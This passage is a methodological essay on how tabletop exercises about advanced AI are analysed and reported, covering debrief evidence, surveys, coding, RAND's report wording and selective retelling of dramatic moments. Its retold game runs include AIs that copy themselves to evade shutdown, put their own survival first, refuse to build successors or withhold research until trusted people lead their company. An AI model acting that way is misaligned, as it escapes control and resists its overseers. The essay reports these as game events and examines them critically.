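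Reasons that players write down during the game can also be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. Hardly any of them believed that its position had influenced them. The minister wrote her turn 1 note without knowing how the game would end, but she may still have misjudged her own motives.

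### Evidence that debriefs work

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples from 31 studies, with a total N of 2,136 that counts individuals in some studies and teams in others. All the studies measured performance before and after a debrief. In 29 samples the researchers compared people or teams only with their own earlier performance, and in the other 17 they used a separate group that had no debrief. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes, and the average study included just over three.

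The pooled effect was d = 0.67, so performance was 0.67 standard deviations higher with a debrief than without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed team would beat about 75 per cent of teams without a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the effect as a 25 per cent improvement, which matches the rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile. It doesn't mean that teams made a quarter fewer mistakes.

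Without three samples that had extremely large effects, d falls to 0.54. Effects were larger in studies that used subjective ratings (1.07) than in those that used objective measures (0.58), which is a good reason not to rely on the impression that everybody got a lot out of a session. Many of the studies lacked random assignment. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur's later meta-analysis of 61 studies (2021) found an overall effect of 0.79 across several kinds of training outcome.

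Debriefs with a facilitator had an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, but the comparison is weak because only two samples lacked a facilitator. If the difference is real, it worsens the conflict between helping players learn and collecting their testimony, because the person who most helps players learn may also have the most influence on what they say.

The evidence that debriefs improve performance is fairly strong. Of the 46 samples, 40 involved simulated tasks and 28 came from medicine, where researchers can often say what good performance looks like. That is seldom possible for a game about advanced AI.

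A lesson can also raise scores without being true. If cutting the power always stops a runaway AI in a simulator, teams that debrief will learn to cut it sooner, and their scores will rise. But the lesson will fail against an AI system that has a copy somewhere else.

### Surveying players' beliefs before and after play

Some organizers also want to know whether playing changes what people believe about AI. CSER surveys Intelligence Rising's players before and after the game. One of the game's stated aims is to make radically transformative AI (AI that could change most of society irreversibly) feel more plausible to them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) listed an evaluation of players by Lara Mani and colleagues as forthcoming, but it does not seem to have appeared. For now, the public evidence that the game changes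 players' beliefs consists largely of its facilitators' impressions.

Many games collect players' views only after play. HvA, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, ran a three-hour AI game for thirty students and staff in December 2024 and published remarks from interviews with players. Such remarks can show what struck players, but not how much their beliefs changed.

Surveys at events other than games offer some useful models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience before and after a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, and a 35-minute conversation. The researchers asked the same four questions both times, taking some of the wording from an earlier survey of AI researchers and a well-known public statement on AI risk. Reusing questions lets others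 compare audiences. The researchers waited until after the event to ask how much people had already heard about the arguments. This avoids priming the audience, but it relies on people's memory just after a session full of those arguments.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated nine statements before and after a reading. Some statements supported concern about AI safety and others opposed it, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Mixing them prevents a person who agrees with everything from looking persuaded.

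Game organizers could copy all of this, and should also match each player's answers from before and after the game, using codes if names are a problem. If ten players rate their worry on a five-point scale and the average rises from 3.0 to 3.6, six players may have moved up a point while four stayed put, or eight may have moved up a point while two moved down a point. The average would not distinguish these cases, and two players who became less worried are worth interviewing. A comparison group that reads the briefing but doesn't play would help to separate the effect of playing from the effect of the information. Another survey three months later would show which changes lasted, and might also get less polite answers, because people who have just spent four hours with the organizers can often guess which answer would please them.

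Even a good survey can only show that a game changed players' minds, not that their new views about AI are right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that AI advances faster in Intelligence Rising than the designers expected in reality, and that they chose this pace to shift players' expectations. A player who goes home expecting transformative AI sooner has responded to a setting in the game, and a slower setting might have moved her the other way. If a fact in the briefing changed her mind, others should examine that fact, which they can do without the game.

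The answers from before play also show what the players already believed. If nine out of ten already thought that a runaway AI was likely, their quick agreement to a shutdown is weak evidence of how a more sceptical cabinet would behave.

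## Turning notes into findings

The analysts of the runaway AI game now have four logs, four stacks of unsigned forms and several hours of audio. To turn these into findings, they label passages, group the labels, compare the groups across runs and decide how to word the result. Readers seldom see the choices analysts make. RAND's Robot Insurgency report makes these choices easier to see, because Smith and colleagues describe their procedure, flag many of their own inferences and publish a table of who played.

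### Coding the notes

Social scientists call this labelling "coding". A code is a short label with a written definition, and an analyst attaches it to every passage that fits. In the AI game, one code might be "asks about side effects", defined as any question about the harm a shutdown would do outside the data centre. A request for a list of hospitals would count, but a question about whether the AI system would survive would not.

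Some codes come from the data collection and management plan. Analysts add others when something they hadn't planned for keeps turning up, such as ministers asking who would have to defend the order on television. An analyst who adds a code while reading the third run's notes has to reread the notes from the first two runs and look for it there. Otherwise the concern will seem to have arisen only late in the series.

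Analysts also need to separate what players said, what they did and what somebody later took them to imply. The interior minister's refusal to sign contains all of these:

| Record of run 2 | Kind of evidence | Finding it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll sign when someone tells me which hospitals go offline" | Said by a player | One minister made her signature conditional on information about hospitals |
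| She signs three minutes after the list arrives | Done by a player | The order followed the list |
| Label: "needs to know what depends on the site" | Inferred by an analyst | None by itself; it needs the other two rows and an argument |

Analysts can check players' words and actions against each other. If a minister calls a shutdown urgent but doesn't sign the order, the analysts have to reconcile the two. RAND's exercises allow less of this, because players recommend actions but never carry them out or bear the consequences.

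Analysts can reasonably infer needs that nobody stated. Four officials who spend twenty minutes working out whom to call in Beijing plainly lack a channel, even if nobody asks for one. But one difficulty usually has several possible remedies. The interior minister would probably have signed sooner if she'd had a register of which services depend on which data centres. She might also have signed sooner with a health official on call, a rule protecting ministers from blame, or a ban on keeping patient records at such sites. Her words and actions fit all four remedies, so recommending the register is the analysts' judgement.

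Grouping notes involves similar choices. One analyst might put questions about hospitals, legal authority and parliamentary scrutiny under "missing information" and recommend better data, while another might put them under "fear of blame" and recommend legal protection. Comparing their labels would reveal the disagreement, as it does with notetakers, but they may have to ask the players to settle it.

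### Words of frequency

Once the notes are coded, analysts have to decide whether to count remarks, people or runs. Suppose each of four runs has 12 players. If one player in every run asks about side effects, the analysts can write "Players in all four runs asked about side effects", although 44 of the 48 players didn't. "One player in each of the four runs asked about side effects" is much harder to misread. If ten players ask in one run and none ask in the others, the analysts can write "Many players asked about side effects", although most of the ten may have been following whoever raised it first.

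A plain plural is vaguer still. "Players wanted a register" is true if two of the 48 did, but most readers will assume general agreement. People who say nothing may agree, disagree or have no opinion. To write "most players", analysts need a question that everybody answered, such as one on the private forms from the debrief.

Even when an issue comes up in all four runs, the evidence is weaker than it sounds. If only half of all comparable groups would raise an issue, four groups in a row would still raise it one time in 16 (0.5⁴). Among 30 such issues, about two would come up in every run by luck. With six runs, the chance for each issue falls to one in 64. These figures assume that the groups are independent and play the same game.

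### RAND's route from notes to findings

Smith and colleagues asked three questions about each run: which issues players tried to resolve, which capabilities they wished for and which playbooks (prepared response plans) they wanted written. When reviewing the notes, the analysts picked out the judgements they considered most critical to the players' decisions.

The three questions work as a small set of codes fixed in advance, and they affect the results. Because two of them are about what is missing, every run will produce a list of missing things. A player's view that existing arrangements would cope is relevant, but it fits none of the codes.

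The report's findings are seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. In nine of these 19 entries, Smith and colleagues credit the main point to players in all the exercises. In two they credit it to players in two exercises, and in one to players in a single exercise. For the other seven, they don't say how many exercises the main point came from. One of those seven is rapid analysis of AI systems, which the summary names as a priority, although a related passage on attribution mentions "multiple participants across all exercises". The wording is most exact on AI-enabled cyberdefence, which "at least some participants" in every exercise supported. That could be as few as four people in total, or many more.

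Some of the inferences that Smith and colleagues flag go much further beyond the players' remarks than others. Players in all four runs questioned whether the United States could shut down large numbers of cyber-physical systems, such as robots, drones and water controls. The analysts inferred a need to know which systems are in use and to work with the companies that run them, which follows closely from the players' doubts. In two runs, players also discussed how the public might react, and the analysts inferred a need to track the public's general mood and its perception of the threat. This inference is less direct, because a government could draw other lessons from the same conversation, for example that it should have a spokesperson ready.

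Some of the verbs also carry a judgement. Smith and colleagues write that participants "recognized" that they would need a plan. People can only recognise something that is true, so the word implies that the players were right while seeming only to report their opinion. "Noted" and "pointed out" also imply this, but "argued" and "said" do not. The report uses both kinds of verb, and nothing suggests that the choice was deliberate.

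The report's summary also states findings more broadly than its body does. In the body, players in one exercise said that a rogue AI would probably have compromised telecommunications, so the government would need secure channels. According to the summary, "many participants" indicated that existing systems could be fatally compromised and that the country would need secure communications and backup systems. The need for backups did come up in all four runs, but joining the two needs in one sentence implies that more participants raised secure communications than the body shows.

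The summary adds that three capabilities "emerged as priorities for participants": rapid analysis, resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Smith and colleagues describe no step in which players rank anything, so the ranking appears to be the analysts' own. It may be a good one, but they don't explain why secure backups made the list and a back channel to China didn't, when the body attributes both to players in all the exercises.

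### Who the participants were

Nearly every finding in the report has "participants" as its subject, so it matters who they were. Adding up the table of players gives 50 people:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
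| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Principals are the most senior officials, the kind who would sit on the committee that the game simulates. Only seven of the 50 players were principals, and 17 had worked in government at either level. Eleven of those 17 played in the fourth run, which left six officials and 33 analysts across the other three. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts.

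A finding that "participants wanted" something therefore mostly describes what policy analysts wanted, or in the fourth run, what officials wanted. Smith and colleagues say in the text that two groups included principals with direct experience of their roles and that two mixed former principals with analysts. Neither description fits the third run, which had no principals. The researchers invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then others who had shown an interest in it, so even the fourth group was probably more attentive to AI than an ordinary cabinet.

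Smith and colleagues sought a mixture of participants because nobody knows which kind of expertise an AGI crisis would require. If eleven officials and a room of junior analysts independently raise the same worry, the professional habits of one group probably don't explain it. The variety therefore strengthens findings credited to "all exercises". It would be more useful if the report also showed where the groups differed. Officials may care more than analysts about who has legal authority to switch off a factory, for example, but readers can't see such a difference in pooled findings.

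The four groups also played slightly different versions of the game. According to a footnote, the organizers used what they learned from earlier runs to make small changes to the scenario and the courses of action offered to players, so as to sharpen the discussion. This is normal practice and probably improved the game. But if the first group got excited about attribution and the organizers then made that part of the briefing clearer, the later groups' interest in it isn't fully independent evidence. If the runs are numbered in the order they were played, the officials also played the most revised version, so an analyst couldn't tell whether they behaved differently because of their experience or because of the changes.

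### From a wish to a national need

The report's leading finding concerns attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. It supports the claim that the United States needs a capability for rapid attribution only with several added premises, each open to objection, though a reader could easily treat the finding and the claim as the same.

1. Players in all four runs wanted faster attribution. They did, but the organizers all but asked for it. The first turn withheld the attacker's identity, and the scenario invited players to discuss how to respond to that uncertainty. A group that has to choose a response without knowing who attacked will naturally ask who attacked. Agreement across four runs may show little more than that four groups understood the problem in front of them.

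2. They wanted it because their decisions depended on it. This premise has the best support. If China was behind the attack, players saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They couldn't easily do both. But players also found "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including stronger defences for critical infrastructure and the isolation of suspect data centres. Many also thought that if the attacker was a rogue AI, an effective response might be nearly impossible, in which case knowing its identity would have helped them less than they hoped.

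3. Real officials would face the same choice. In reality, intelligence agencies and allies would be collecting evidence while the committee met, and officials would have more than two hours. Attribution is also most valuable when the possible culprits call for incompatible responses, as they do in this scenario because the designers wrote it that way. After an attack with one plausible author, it would change less.

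4. The United States can't already do this well enough. Many players believed that current capabilities would be insufficient, and some had held jobs in which they might know. Their belief is still testimony about agencies outside the game. Analysts could get better evidence by asking those agencies what they can do and how long it takes.

5. Somebody could build the capability. Players themselves were unsure what form it should take. They noted that most AI talent works in the private sector and that the government would depend on information from the owners of affected networks. A two-hour discussion can't establish whether an investment would produce reliable answers within a week.

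6. It would be worth more than other uses of the same money. No player had a budget. The no-regret measures compete for the same funds, and by the players' own account they would help whether or not anyone identified the attacker.

The recommendation may well be right, but most of the support for it has to come from outside the four runs. Smith and colleagues claim less than the full argument would need. They say that the capabilities on their list "may be worthy of development", that the list covers only what came up in these exercises, and that the whole report is an initial view. Their plan for further runs would also test the second premise, by giving future players the ability to attribute the attack quickly and seeing whether it helps. If players who know the culprit from the start make clearly different recommendations and feel better able to act, that would be much stronger evidence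 than another four groups asking for the information.

They think the US government probably won't be able to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect it to respond to crises as they come, so it makes sense to rehearse some of them in exercises. When nobody knows which factors in a problem matter, watching varied people work through an example can show which ones they consider. RAND had used the Day After format in this way long before. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise in which senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries worked through an imaginary crisis, so that analysts could identify key issues and starting points for policy.

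An exercise that brings issues to light doesn't rank them. Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness rather than prediction, but deciding what to prepare for first still requires some view of how likely and how serious each issue is.

### Wording in other AI exercises

Some other reports on AI exercises word their findings more informatively. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a RAND game in which China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. In the second turn, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the US government for support. Several of the report's findings are conditional. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's. Players who emphasised safety risks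 were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

Readers learn more from this than from being told what "participants" favoured, because they can consider which of the two beliefs they share. They still don't learn how many players held each. Predd and colleagues also write that these beliefs "motivated" the recommendations, which is a claim about cause. Some players may have favoured a hard line on China from the start and found their reasons during the discussion. Asking players in writing, before play, about the relative dangers would have helped to establish whether the beliefs came first.

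A ranking needs a stated method, because the method determines what the ranking measures. Shenk and colleagues write that participants in the Viral Uplift game, which was about an engineered pandemic, identified better biological surveillance and early warning as "the highest-priority capability need". A vote by the 119 players would show their preferences, but a count of mentions would show only how much they discussed the subject, and surveillance is bound to come up often in a game about an escaped virus.

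The word "dominated" is similarly unclear in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which covers three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet facing criminals who exploit a government-backed AI model. In the second turn, a rival model appears with openly available weights (the files needed to run it), and governments have even less control over it. Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated discussion across all three sessions, but they list seven. Readers can't tell whether all seven came up in every session, or whether "dominated" refers to speaking time, the number of speakers or the observers' impression.

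These sessions have a clear advantage over Robot Insurgency, since "participants" here means 45 to 60 senior officials. The difficulty is separating what the players did from what the scenario made true. Shamir and colleagues report that governments in the crisis depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them, but the scenario built in that dependence by giving governments no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves. They also report that national agencies "lacked a baseline assessment" of how exposed they were to AI-enabled attacks. This could describe the fictional agencies or the officials' real ones, and only the second reading would tell a government something new. The report also describes specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations as more useful than broad warnings. Every player sat in the cabinet and nobody played the recipients, so this reflects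 what ministers expected to be useful.

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) goes further and presents advice as a finding. It reports on a one-day workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for AI in 2030, under the Chatham House Rule. The workshop was closer to a structured discussion than to a game with moves. The report's "overarching finding" is that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Normally an argument connects a finding to a recommendation, but the report's overarching recommendation nearly repeats the finding, that governments must start preparing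 now for much the same range of futures.

The finding also resembles what the organizers brought to the workshop. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, and participants received a background paper describing the scenarios beforehand. The executive summary draws on both the discussion and published literature, and the long middle part adapts the background paper. Only an appendix is meant to summarize what participants said on the day. Cass-Beggs and da Mota disclose all of this and call the findings preliminary. They also invited participants to comment on a draft, a useful check that doesn't appear in the procedure Smith and colleagues describe. They warn that the final text doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's view, and citing the workshop as evidence that 30 experts concluded governments must prepare for superintelligence overlooks that warning. The participants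 may have believed this, or they may only have been discussing what would follow if the scenarios came true.

Attribution to the players can also disappear when RAND shortens its own reports. In the Two Moonshots report, players discussed having to judge whether technical claims about AI were true. In a newsletter summary of the same six runs, Girven calls this "the need for credible technical verification", a theme that "emerged". This wording leaves out the players and presents a judgement they found difficult as something the country lacks.

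*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026), RAND's largest report so far, makes the same shift within a single web page. The report draws on 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026. Its page opens with the warning that disruption from AGI "could outpace every tool the government currently has". Supporting that claim would require a review of the government's tools, which economists and lawyers are better placed to do than players. Further down, the heading "Labor displacement could overwhelm existing safety nets" makes a claim about the world, while the sentence beneath it reports that players "across nearly every game" warned of rapid job losses. The page's abstract refers to the issues, capabilities and recommendations "that participants believe necessary", but the short description that RAND attaches to shared links uses the word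 "needed" instead.

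## Selective reporting of dramatic moments

Suppose that in the third run of the runaway AI game, the prime minister declares martial law and sends troops to the data centre, while in the other three runs nobody mentions the army. The organizers could fairly report that ministers put off the shutdown in three runs and called in troops in one, even though this leaves out nearly everything the players said. Writing only "In our game, the government sent in the army" would be true but would mislead readers about the series.

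Both accounts leave things out, but a summary roughly keeps the proportions of the record, so somebody who later reads all four logs won't be very surprised. Selective reporting means choosing what to tell because it is striking, without showing readers what else there was to choose from. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the account would have changed if the unreported runs had gone differently. If troops had appeared in all four runs, the organizers would have had to rewrite their summary, but the sentence about the army could have stayed the same.

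### Three filters

People favor dramatic moments over dull ones at three stages of reporting. Someone chooses which runs to write up, then which moments within a run to describe, and finally journalists and other writers choose which details to repeat.

Players seldom publish accounts of uneventful games, so the published record can mislead even if every account is accurate. For example, if three of 30 runs end in a world war, and players write up all three but only three of the other 27, half of the published accounts will describe a world war, although only a tenth of the runs ended in one.

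Within a run, an invasion is easier to write about than an argument over procedure, even if the finding came from the argument. The interior minister's 37-minute delay would make a poor story, so a writer with 800 words might well skip it and describe the AI system copying itself to a second data centre, an event the control team had decided on its own.

Journalists then work from what the organizers and players give them, and they need a reason for readers to care. Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), said that six years of Intelligence Rising games "validates" growing alarm about reckless competition over unsafe technology. But the designers built a race between rival states and companies into the game, so seeing one in play can't confirm that a real race will turn out badly.

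### The arithmetic of "it happened in our game"

If an event has probability p in each run, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An event with a 10 per cent chance per run has about an 88 per cent chance of happening at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.9²⁰). In 43 runs, the number of Intelligence Rising games behind the 2024 study, that chance is about 99 per cent.

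| Chance per run | 1 run | 4 runs | 20 runs | 43 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 18% | 35% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the chance is the same in each, which is only roughly true when organizers revise a game or players return.

The columns of the table also show how little a reader learns from the bare statement that a war happened. Suppose one person thinks a run of the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war and another thinks the chance is 50 per cent. If the organizers announce a single run in advance and it ends in war, that is evidence for the second view, under which the outcome was five times as likely. If the organizers have played 43 times and report that a war happened, both people expected to hear this, and neither has a reason to change their estimate.

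Even a single run can mislead in this way, because nobody says beforehand which dramatic event they are looking for. A scenario about advanced AI might have 20 separate events that would make a good story, such as a coup, a leak, a missile strike or an AI system that blackmails its maker. If each has only a 5 per cent chance, about 64 per cent of runs will contain at least one. Readers should therefore expect most runs to include something remarkable.

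### Accounts of the AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project describes its tabletop exercise as a whole on its *About Us* page, and several players have written about particular runs, so readers can compare the two kinds of account. The game takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organizers start there because they consider it the last point at which their forecast is anywhere near robust.

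The organizers have run the exercise more than 30 times. They write that most runs end with superintelligence and that there are always cyberattacks. Taiwan is "sometimes" invaded, and "in a few cases" the conflict grows into a third world war. This does summarize the runs, since different results would have required different words, but only coarsely. "A few" might mean three runs or six, which would be 10 or 20 per cent of 30, and the organizers don't report which kinds of players or starting conditions were associated with the wars. They also say that more than a dozen exercises informed *AI 2027*. Many of the others presumably came after its publication, when players could have read its two endings before playing.

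Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, published an account of a single run in June 2025 in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, under the headline "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk". He was one of a dozen players and played the AI, rolling dice to determine its values. It wasn't evil, but when its own survival conflicted with the good of humanity, it had to choose survival.

Adler tells readers about the dice before anything else happens, so a careful reader knows that the AI's willingness to betray people was an instruction to the player. He also explains that AI abilities in the game advance at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, that each half-hour round represents a few months, and that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. Somebody who retells the story as "in a wargame, the AI chose to save itself" presents a roll of the dice as a finding. The dice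 also complicate any count of how often the AIs in these games turn out to be dangerous. Adler's account is still interesting as a report of what a well-informed person thought of when he had to pursue the AI's goals.

Another player took part in two runs with opposite results. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. A reader who saw only one of these accounts could conclude that a capable government can handle the problem, or that it can't, depending on which one they saw.

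The player discloses both premises and offers an explanation. The United States leads in computing power, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, but it has little to offer an American government that doesn't want to stop. That is plausible, but two runs can't establish it. The AI's goals, which its player draws at random, and the people in the room may have differed between the runs. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and wanted to try the scenario again, which suggests he doesn't think the premise settles the outcome.

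The fullest account of one of these games comes from an adaptation of the AI Futures Project's exercise. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, developed this version and ran it in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal movement. In the scenario, set in 2029, China was selling an AI-run system for farming caged chickens, both in China and across Africa. Players took the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media for four rounds over three hours.

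Play included many dramatic moments. The US government revoked or froze the charitable status of some advocacy groups. A donor tried to assassinate the president, and parts of the media then treated the attacker as an antihero. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike worked until the company had AGI and no longer needed them.

Sentient Futures opens with a summary of the general course of play, in which great-power moves and worries about food supply kept pushing animal welfare aside, rather than with the assassination attempt. The report also includes the set-up, a list of events, players' remarks (one said "The game made me sad"), materials for running the game and a section on limitations. In that section, the organizers say that next time they would push players to spend more of their actions on animals. This admission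 is useful because it means welfare may have lost out partly because the players found the AI race more absorbing. The list of events doesn't separate what players chose from what facilitators ruled, so readers can't tell who decided that the public would half admire an assassin.

Sentient Futures reports that "across all runs" the game ended in escalation between the United States and China, a less dramatic claim but the one that needs the most care. It describes three runs, one of which used the original AI Futures game unchanged. All three derive from a scenario that begins with an American company and China racing each other, so the shared outcome may reflect the game's design more than where AI is heading.

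### Millennium Challenge 2002

AI games are too recent to show what happens to a story over decades, but the US military's Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise in the summer of 2002, is old enough. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. A blue team of 350 played the American side, and a red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played an unnamed enemy that most participants took for Iraq or Iran.

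Most people who have heard of the exercise know about one engagement. Van Riper struck first, with a barrage of missiles and a swarm of speedboats full of explosives. He sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, in what he remembered as five or ten minutes. The organizers then refloated the fleet.

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) tells the rest of the story, using the official report and interviews with most of the senior officers. Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise a landing within a 36-hour window, so the commander, General Buck Kernan, felt he had to carry on. After its ships were refloated, the blue team applied what it had learned and beat off the red team's later attacks. The organizers then forbade Van Riper's red team to fire on transport aircraft and ordered it to put its air defences out in the open. Van Riper gave up command after six days, and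 his angry email reached the *Army Times*.

The refloating was defensible, since stopping a three-week exercise in its first days would have wasted the other engagements. The later restrictions did more damage, because they determined results that officials then presented as findings. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, conceded in a 752-page report that play was constrained until "the end state was scripted". It also attributed the initial surprise largely to the blue team's reliance on familiar American tactics, and the team's eventual success mostly to superior forces. According to Zenko, the public couldn't read the report until 2010.

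In 2002 the public had two shorter versions. Sean Naylor's *Army Times* article, which Fabius Maximus reprinted in *An autopsy of the 2002 Millennium Challenge war games* (2008), opened with Van Riper's charge that the organizers had rigged the game to make their concepts look sound. Pentagon officials replied that the game had validated all 11 major concepts, and they played down the loss of the fleet. They were reporting selectively too, but chose the less dramatic parts. Joint Forces Command had also claimed success for the previous year's exercise, in which the organizers declared 21 buried missiles destroyed although the blue team had never found them. Without the leak and the sunken carrier, the command's version of Millennium Challenge would probably have gone unchallenged for years.

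The ten minutes have only grown in importance since then. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, say they teach the exercise as a "poster child" for how not to run a wargame. Gary Anderson was on the red team. When the Pentagon partly declassified an after-action report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) began its account with the ten-minute defeat. During the American operation against Iran in March 2026, the story spread across Reddit and X. The title of Hot Air's opinion piece *America Lost an Infamous Wargame to Iran. That's Why We're Winning Now* (2026) identifies the unnamed enemy as Iran, treats one lost engagement as the loss of the whole wargame, and credits that loss for American success 24 years later.

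Zenko complains that people usually tell the story from Van Riper's point of view alone. Such accounts mainly leave out the rest of the play. A naval planner would want to know how a fleet that expected the attack fared against it, and the later engagements offer some evidence, though it is weak because of the limits on the red team. The accounts also leave out the blue commander, General B. B. Bell, who said the red team had "sunk my damn navy" and thought everybody had learned from it. By his own estimate, he went on to set up at least 20 red teams in later commands.

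### The Transition Integrity Project

Millennium Challenge's official report was long, cautious in places and unavailable. The Transition Integrity Project published its report within weeks and had already emphasized some of the dramatic moments in it.

In June 2020, the Transition Integrity Project brought together more than 100 current and former officials, campaign leaders and other experts for four tabletop exercises about that year's US presidential election. According to its report, *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020), the results of all four were "alarming". The organizers judged it highly likely that the election would be legally and politically chaotic and that President Trump would contest the result by legal and other means.

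Few readers met the exercises in that form. The best-known scene came from a scenario in which Trump won the electoral college but lost the popular vote. John Podesta, who had chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, played Joe Biden and refused to concede, and western states threatened to secede. *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020), a September bulletin from the conservative group Judicial Watch with a subtitle about seizing power, presented players' moves in an imagined crisis as their party's intentions. On the other side, the Brad Blog's *Experts from Both Parties Find a Constitutional Crisis Over Election Results ALMOST Inevitable* (2020), which introduced an interview with Nils Gilman, one of the project's founders, presented the simulated crisis as a forecast.

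Four exercises can't show that a crisis is almost inevitable, partly because the organizers chose the four scenarios. Rosa Brooks, another organizer, wrote in a *Washington Post* article, which Election Law Blog excerpted as *Rosa Brooks WaPo opinion piece*, that the group wanted to know the worst thing that could happen. She added that a Biden landslide had led to a fairly orderly transfer of power, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that all four results were alarming. The results can't be read as odds either, because the organizers chose to make a landslide one of the four scenarios, whatever its real chance was.

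*Getting from November to January* (2020), an organizer's article in The American Interest, kept closer to the purpose of the exercise. It described grave risks in the eleven weeks after election day but also many chances to reduce them if people began planning early. Headlines about inevitability omit those chances. Trump did contest the result, but that doesn't show how much the games contributed to the forecast, because the organizers were also relying on his public refusal to promise that he would accept the outcome.

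### What the Chatham House Rule hides

Under the Chatham House Rule, readers who doubt a dramatic story don't know which participants to ask about it. This anonymity protects officials who would otherwise stay away or say only what their ministry has approved, and many games about AI couldn't attract serious players without it.

The Rule does make each kind of claim harder to judge. The player who saw humans win one run and AIs win the other cited it when withholding their own role and the other players' names. "The AIs won easily" is a winner's opinion if that player played the winning AI, but it might be an excuse if they played China. An observer's verdict would be more reliable than either.

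Anonymity also makes it hard to count events. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's games, one player described a game in which all the AIs were misaligned (they had goals their makers didn't intend) and refused to build more powerful successors. Another remembered an American AI that refused to do more research until people it trusted were in charge of the company, but wasn't sure whether this was the same game. Another participant replied that they were probably different games, and described one in which the AI was well-meaning but distrusted its company's leaders. Since even the players were unsure which stories came from the same game, an outsider who collects such stories will probably count some of them twice.

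The Rule protects only people's identities, so organizers can follow it and still publish the number of runs, the dates, the starting conditions and the order of events. They can also give a rough breakdown of the players, as Smith and colleagues do, if the groups are large enough to hide individuals. An organizer who cites the Rule to avoid saying how many times a game has been played is withholding information it doesn't cover.

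### Games whose results stay private

Some organizers publish nothing, so the public knows only that a game took place. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through scenarios in which the public and politicians turn on them after an AI catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises covering "a range of potential scenarios" and said that these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company released any results.

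Two other outlets retold the story within about twelve hours. Curi had mentioned the Pentagon's wargames as an example of how common scenario planning is, but *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) referred to "Pentagon-style war games". Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) has some basis for the word "inevitable", since Curi reported that many leading researchers and executives expect a major incident. But that was their opinion about the world, and anyone who reads only the headline could easily think the games had led them to it.

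It isn't clear how much of this activity was a game. Curi describes the planning as red-teaming of worst cases, aimed mainly at educating members of Congress. That might involve role-play, or only a slide deck and a list of phone numbers. The companies want to influence the laws that politicians consider after a disaster. If a company later tells a committee that its exercises have shown the need for a particular rule, the committee won't know how many exercises there were or whether any gave evidence against the rule. Scientists have the same difficulty with unpublished studies, but other researchers can usually repeat a study.

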